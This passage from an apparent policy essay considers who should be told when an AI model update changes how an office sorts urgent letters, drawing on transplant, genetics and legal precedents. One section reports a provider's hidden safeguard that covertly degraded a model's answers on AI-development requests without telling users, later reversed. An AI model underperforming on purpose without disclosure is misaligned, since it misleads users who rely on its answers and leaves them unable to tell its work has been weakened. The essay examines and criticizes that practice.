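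The result would be different if the office used the same model to decide who receives a benefit. The office would then be the provider of a high-risk system, like the company in one of CERRE's examples that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system. If the stricter version amounted to a substantial modification, the office would need a new conformity assessment. It could break the law by not getting one, because it didn't make the update and might not know about it.

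Arguably, the company behind the endpoint should be responsible instead. Under the Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider, and the company made the change. But this reading would make the company responsible for thousands of systems it has never seen, including some whose purpose it doesn't know. A court seems unlikely to go that far. CERRE treats the relationship between changes to a general-purpose model and the high-risk systems built on it as an open question.

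The company has duties of its own, which the Digital Omnibus did not postpone when it postponed the high-risk rules. It must keep its model's technical documentation up to date and make it available to organizations that build systems on the model. This documentation includes the model's intended tasks, capabilities and limitations. The office can't use it to predict what will happen to a letter from a tenant whose rent is due on Friday, because the company has never seen the office's definition of "urgent".

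Data-protection law would require the office to review its risk assessment if the update had made the sorting riskier for the people who write in. The office has the letters and the definition it would need for that review, but it doesn't know that anything has changed. The provider knows when the update happened but has no reason to think it changed how this customer's letters are sorted. Both could comply with their reporting duties while another 100 urgent letters a month are sorted as routine.

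## Who should be told, and what the notice should say

The letter office and its provider may have no legal duty to tell anyone about an update that makes the model miss 100 more urgent letters a month, but they can still have good reasons to do so.

### Four premises

If a person relies on a category that an update has changed, or may have changed, someone should tell them, provided that they could do something useful with the information and that the burden of telling them is smaller than the harm it would prevent.

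As a rough calculation, a notice is worth sending if

$$p\,a\,h>c$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the update changed the recipient's outcome, $a$ is the chance that the recipient then prevents some harm, $h$ is the size of that harm, and $c$ is the burden of the notice, including the time spent reading it.

Suppose a stricter version moves 300 of the month's 10,000 letters out of the urgent pile. A notice costs $1, and one in ten of the people whose letters moved could avoid a $50 loss by phoning. Notices sent to all 10,000 writers would be worth an average of 15 cents each, much less than they cost, while notices sent only to the 300 would be worth $5 each. An email to the person who runs the sorting system costs almost nothing and could protect all 300.

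Some people would reject the third premise because they think an institution owes people an honest account of how it treats them, even if they can't use it. This view has some force when the institution is a state agency and the writer can't take her letter elsewhere. But an office that accepts it still has to decide how much to explain and to whom, and that depends partly on who could use the information.

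### What each recipient could do

The case for giving notice is clearest for the system owner, the person in the office responsible for the sorting. She relies on every label, and if she hears in time, she can run the office's saved letters through both versions, delay the switch or move the threshold. Nobody knows yet whether any letter will be sorted differently, but giving notice takes so little effort that even a small chance justifies it.

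Staff develop habits around the labels, such as checking letters about evictions and trusting the model on medical ones. A message that only announces an update doesn't tell them what to do differently. If the owner tells them that medical letters moved to the routine pile in testing, they can check those letters for a few weeks. In the box-inspection experiment by Bansal and colleagues, workers discovered an update's new errors only by losing money on them. A notice that describes the errors could help staff recognize them sooner.

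People who use the office's statistics may never see a letter. If the urgent share falls from 10% to 8% after a model update, a finance director might conclude that fewer people are in trouble and cut the budget. A notice would let her mark a break in the series. The office would help her more by running one month's letters through both versions and publishing both urgent counts, say 1,000 and 800. She could then scale the earlier figures down by a fifth, though the ratio may vary with the mix of mail. An auditor also needs the exact model names, because a test result applies only to the configuration that produced it.

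The people who write in have the most to lose. A tenant who learns that her letter is in the routine pile can phone the office, and she may be the only one who knows that her landlord has set a date. But once the office has found her letter, staff can read and answer it, which may take no longer than writing to her about the update. A notice matters more when the office can't repair the harm on its own, for example if she missed a deadline while waiting and could now ask for an extension.

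| Recipient | Sender and timing | What the notice must contain |
|---|---|---|
| System owner | The provider, before the change | The date; the model names and regions; what is changing (weights, standing instructions, filters or routing); any known change in strictness; how long the old version will remain available |
| Staff | The system owner, before the new labels arrive | Which kinds of letter move, and in which direction; a few examples; what to check and for how long; whom to tell about odd labels |
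| Users and auditors of statistics | The system owner, with the first new figures | The date of the break; the number of moves in each direction; the noise floor; both versions' counts for the same letters; the exact model names |
| People whose cases moved | The office, as soon as it knows | What happened to their case, in plain words; what the office has done about it; what they can do and by when; how to reach a person |

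### Leaving it to a public changelog

A provider could reasonably list every change on a dated public page and send no other notice. All customers get the same information, and journalists and researchers can use the page to check the provider's record. The provider also doesn't have to decide which changes are important, which it would do without knowing its customers' categories and with some interest in calling changes minor. Most customers who rent a model through an endpoint employ someone technical who can subscribe to the page.

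A changelog rarely reaches anyone except the system owner, and it may not reach her in time. Google's changelog announced the replacement of Gemini 3.7 Flash only after it had happened. A vague entry, such as "improved performance", would also be useless to her.

A dispute in Arkansas shows what can go wrong when a public notice leaves out the main change. In 2016, the state began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. Some people lost many hours although their condition hadn't improved. The state had published a notice of its new rules, but the plaintiffs in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* argued that it hadn't properly disclosed the switch. In 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against using the algorithm, and in 2018 a trial judge struck down the rule because the public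 notice was defective. The lawsuit also revealed an error in how the software handled cerebral palsy.

In this case, software replaced people rather than an earlier version of the software. Those who lost hours of care knew about the change at once, but they had no usable explanation of it. If the state had clearly described the new method beforehand, disabled people and their lawyers could have challenged it before it cut anyone's care.

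### Giving notice above a threshold of importance

People stop reading notices that seldom matter. If an update moves four thank-you notes out of the urgent pile, telling all the staff wastes their time and makes them more likely to ignore the next notice. The office can instead notify them only when a change passes a threshold, and can base that threshold on the harm involved, so that one misfiled letter about suicide counts for more than fifty misfiled thank-you notes.

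Medical genetics has used a similar approach for years. A laboratory classifies a variant in a patient's DNA on a scale from benign to pathogenic (disease-causing), with "uncertain significance" in the middle. As evidence accumulates, the laboratory may move the variant to another category, although the patient's DNA hasn't changed. *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation* (Sentell and Zawati, 2025) reviews how often this happens and who should tell the patient.

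In one study of more than 1.9 million hereditary cancer tests, 4.7% of variants changed category over two decades. Most moved towards benign, but about a fifth of the changes were upgrades to pathogenic or likely pathogenic. In another study, 7% of patients had a reclassified variant, and about 12% of the reclassifications could have significantly changed their care. On those figures, fewer than one patient in a hundred would need an urgent call.

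A committee of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics says the laboratory should tell the doctor who ordered the test about significant reclassifications, the doctor should make reasonable efforts to reach the patient, and the patient should keep the doctor informed of any new address. It also says doctors should warn patients before the test that its interpretation may change. The European Society of Human Genetics, in *Recontacting patients in clinical genetics services*, also treats recontact as a shared responsibility and says it should depend on how useful the new information would be to the patient.

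The letter office could copy this chain. The provider would tell the system owner about an update, and the owner would test it and tell the people it seriously affected. In the acknowledgement every writer receives, the office could mention that software sorts the mail and explain how to ask for a person.

When responsibility is shared, each party can wait for another to act. Sentell and Zawati cite a survey in which 59% of clinicians thought laboratories should trigger a reinterpretation, while only 39% of laboratory directors agreed. They found no law that explicitly requires routine reinterpretation. Under European guidance, a laboratory doesn't have to keep searching for new evidence, but once it changes a variant's category, it must update its reports and contact the doctors of patients who may be affected. By the same reasoning, the provider should give the first notice of a model update,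 because it made the change and knows when it happened.

A threshold also requires somebody to measure the change first, for each group of writers as well as for the mail as a whole.

### Writing to each person whose outcome would differ

Individual notice has the most direct justification, because the person whose letter was reclassified is the one who waits. She may know facts that would change the decision, and she can't appeal a change she doesn't know about. An office that has to write to everyone whose outcome changes also has a strong incentive to test updates before using them.

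American kidney transplantation provides a close precedent. Candidates move up the list as they build up waiting time. One way to start is to have an estimated filtration rate (a measure of how well the kidneys clean the blood) of 20 or less. For decades, common formulas raised this estimate for Black patients, by 21% in one widely used version, so they could reach the threshold later than others with the same test results. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, prohibited such formulas in July 2022. From January 2023, it gave transplant programs a year to find Black candidates who had lost waiting time and apply to have it restored.

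The correction depended on whether the new formula would have changed a candidate's category. Poff (2022), in *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)*, a briefing for the network's board, gives two examples. A candidate whose estimate falls from 22 to 19 under the new formula crosses the threshold of 20 and qualifies for an earlier start date. A candidate whose estimate falls from 14 to 11 doesn't qualify, because the old formula already put them below 20.

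Two committees disagreed about whom to tell. The Minority Affairs Committee first voted for one notice to every candidate, to limit the paperwork. The Kidney Transplantation Committee wanted one notice inviting all candidates to send in old records and a second telling only those registered as Black whether they qualified. The committees eventually agreed to send both notices to everyone, because they thought transparency mattered more than the extra work. That is broader than individual notice requires, since many recipients had nothing to gain.

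A sample letter published by the Organ Donation Alliance (2023) shows that such a notice needs little technical explanation. It tells the patient that their records identify them as Black or African American and that they may therefore be eligible for an adjustment. It describes the laboratory report the program needs, promises to look for it with the patient's doctor or dialysis center, and gives a phone number for questions.

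HCPLive (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates gained waiting time through the correction, with a median gain of 1.7 years. Boston Medical Center's *New study finds early success in a nationwide intervention* associates the policy with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. But programs had to apply for every eligible candidate, whether or not the candidate replied, so these figures don't show the effect of the letters.

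Some programs apparently told candidates about the policy without saying how it affected them. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) describes a stricter rule. Each program must tell every candidate whether it found the necessary records and whether it applied for extra time. If it applied, it must report the result to the candidate within 10 business days of receiving it. Several committees objected to sending these notices to people already on the list, because doing so would take staff away from other work. The Minority Affairs Committee kept the requirement but gave programs a year to comply, and OPTN (2025) set the deadline at September 11, 2026.

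The letter office would have a harder time identifying who was affected than the transplant programs. Anyone with the right blood test can still calculate the old kidney estimate, and the formula gives the same answer every time, but a language model may label the same letter differently on different runs. In the earlier worked example, rerunning an unchanged version altered 1.5% of the labels, so two runs on 10,000 letters would differ on about 150 even without an update. The office should rerun any letters whose labels differ between versions before telling anyone that an update affected them. It also has no reason to write to someone whose letter changed piles but was answered the same afternoon.

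These positions are compatible. The provider should notify every system owner directly and keep a public changelog. The owner can use a threshold to decide what to tell the staff and the users of the statistics. Individual notices are worth sending when a person has suffered, or may still suffer, a consequence that the office can't put right without that person's help.

### Three objections

The two monitoring studies by Chauvin and colleagues suggest that system owners would not receive too many notices to read. They found roughly one to two and a half changes per endpoint per year, though their tests may have missed smaller ones. A provider that emailed customers about every server patch would send many more notices, but it could list routine patches in the changelog and email customers only about new weights, standing instructions, filters or routing rules. Writing to the public is a more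 serious burden, but Poff notes that transplant programs can give their notices by phone, by email or at an appointment, and can often combine them.

Providers can also object, correctly, that they don't know their customers' categories. But they can tell all their customers what is changing and keep the old version available long enough for them to test their own cases. The transplant network had the same difficulty. According to HRSA, the federal agency that oversees it, the network didn't collect data on which formula each program had used, so it couldn't tell whose waiting time was wrong and required the programs to find out.

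The third objection is that nobody has a right to keep an error made in their favor. If the old version wrongly marked a complaint about library opening hours as urgent, the person who sent it has no claim to a fast answer next time. For a single complaint of this kind, the objection seems right, and the office doesn't owe the sender a notice.

The case against notifying people is weaker when they have made plans around the category. Sentell and Zawati describe a study of an inherited heart disease in which 10% of patients lost their diagnosis after a laboratory downgraded a variant. These patients had no reason to want a wrong diagnosis, but they needed to know about the change because they might have been living with treatment or restrictions they didn't need. A notice also lets people dispute the claim that the old category was wrong. Someone in Arkansas whose care hours fell might have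 had too many before, or the software might have mishandled their condition.

### When secrecy is meant to protect something

The remaining objection is that notice can help attackers. If a bank announces exactly how its new fraud model differs from the old one, criminals can adapt to it. A provider that tells users whenever a filter catches a request also helps them find ones that get through.

Anthropic relied on an argument like this in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. If the model's safeguards flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic promised in its launch announcement to inform users whenever this happened. But another, invisible safeguard made answers less effective for requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems used to train them.

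The company disclosed this in the model's system card, a 319-page technical and safety report. In a passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), it noted that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. It argued that enforcing the rule this way would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but critics argued that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. About a day after the release, the company apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible. It would openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and give API customers a reason for each refusal.

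A company statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, gives the best case for Anthropic's original decision to use an invisible safeguard. Users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, so it catches fewer harmless requests and lets the company release the model sooner. Anthropic concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

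Fable 5 had the safeguard from the day of its release, so no update had changed how it handled a user's requests, and a letter-sorting office would almost certainly never have triggered it. The episode matters here because it tested secrecy as a reason for not telling users how a system treats them. Anthropic reversed its decision under heavy criticism, which doesn't prove that the hidden safeguard failed or that secrecy is never justified. A spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives with a visible safeguard. But Anthropic had made its safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons visible from the start, and those protect against dangers at least as serious.

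Users could learn from a long document that the safeguard existed, but not whether it had weakened a particular answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that with the openly announced fallbacks, even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. An auditor therefore needs a record attached to each answer as well as a general notice.

A provider can usually announce a change without revealing how to evade it. If a provider adds a filter that may block letters mentioning suicide, the letter office needs to know the date of the change and the subject affected, but not the filter's exact rules. During an attack, a provider or a bank might reasonably delay the notice for a few days. Even then, it could give an auditor the details in confidence, so that someone outside the team that made the change can check it.

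### Suspending a system until someone has tested it

A notice achieves little if the system owner reads it and does nothing. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a stricter rule for banks that use AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to help choose and carry out actions. When a provider releases a new version of the model, the bank must immediately suspend every affected agent. It must then discard the record of normal reasoning it used to monitor the agent, run a new set of tests, and restore the agent only if it passes. The rule allows no exceptions for agents in the two higher-risk tiers.

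A suspended agent may also stop others that depend on its work. In a simulation of 17 agents, the failure of one blocked six more. But the simulation used artificial data without running a language model, and it imitated a failed test rather than a provider's update, so it can't show how many harmful changes the rule would catch or what the interruptions would cost. The proposal also relies on the bank's software checking with the provider which version is running, so it could miss an update released under the same name.

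Suspension makes sense for an agent that can trade or refuse loans without a person's approval, since one bad day could be very expensive. At the letter office, suspending the model would leave staff to search about 500 letters a day for the 50 urgent ones, and the delay could easily do more harm than the update. The office would do better to stay on the old version until it has finished testing the new one. If the provider has already withdrawn the old version, staff could read a sample of the routine pile each day until testing is done.

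### When the old category was wrong, disputed or impossible to recover

Suppose an update lets the model recognize urgent letters about evictions that it used to miss. People who write now don't need a notice, because their letters are sorted correctly, but people who wrote last year may need one. The office should run last year's letters through the new version, have staff read those that would now be urgent, and contact anyone it can still help. *From Genetics to Genomics*, an article on medical liability, says that doctors have always had a duty to try to recontact patients if their original advice was wrong when they gave it. If the advice was sound at the time, American courts have recognized such a duty in only two limited circumstances. A clearly urgent letter sorted as routine was misclassified from the start, so by analogy its writer has the stronger moral claim to hear from the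 office.

Where no right answer exists, the office can't truthfully tell the tenant that either version made a mistake. Expert databases in genetics may likewise classify the same variant differently, and it may still be unclear years later whether the first classification was wrong. People who use the statistics should still be told about the change, because it affects the totals whichever version was right. It would help the tenant more if the manager decided which pile such letters belong in and added that to the instruction. Until then, staff could treat the disputed letters as urgent, which would take a little of their time but ensure that nobody in that group waits because of the update.

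Deciding whom to tell is hardest when the old version is gone and nobody can tell whose category changed. Missing records caused the same difficulty in the kidney correction. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) followed 274 Black candidates at a Chicago transplant center that had written to everyone on its list. Of these, 109 gained waiting time, by an average of 2.7 years. Another 104 gained none because the center couldn't find the old laboratory results it needed. The remaining 61 had died, left the list or already received a transplant.

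A notice that requires people to prove their loss therefore favors those with complete records. Obayemi and colleagues suggest assigning staff to help patients request old results from clinics and dialysis centers. The committees behind the policy also considered giving every approved candidate the same amount of time, but Poff explains that they rejected this because individual losses varied so much. Giving some candidates more time than they lost would put others at a disadvantage, because moving one person up a transplant list moves others down.

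The letter office can be more generous and write to everyone whose letter arrived after the update and is still waiting. It could admit that it can't tell which letters the update affected and offer to have a person read any of them on request. It needs the date of the update to know whom to include, and may have to get that date from the provider.
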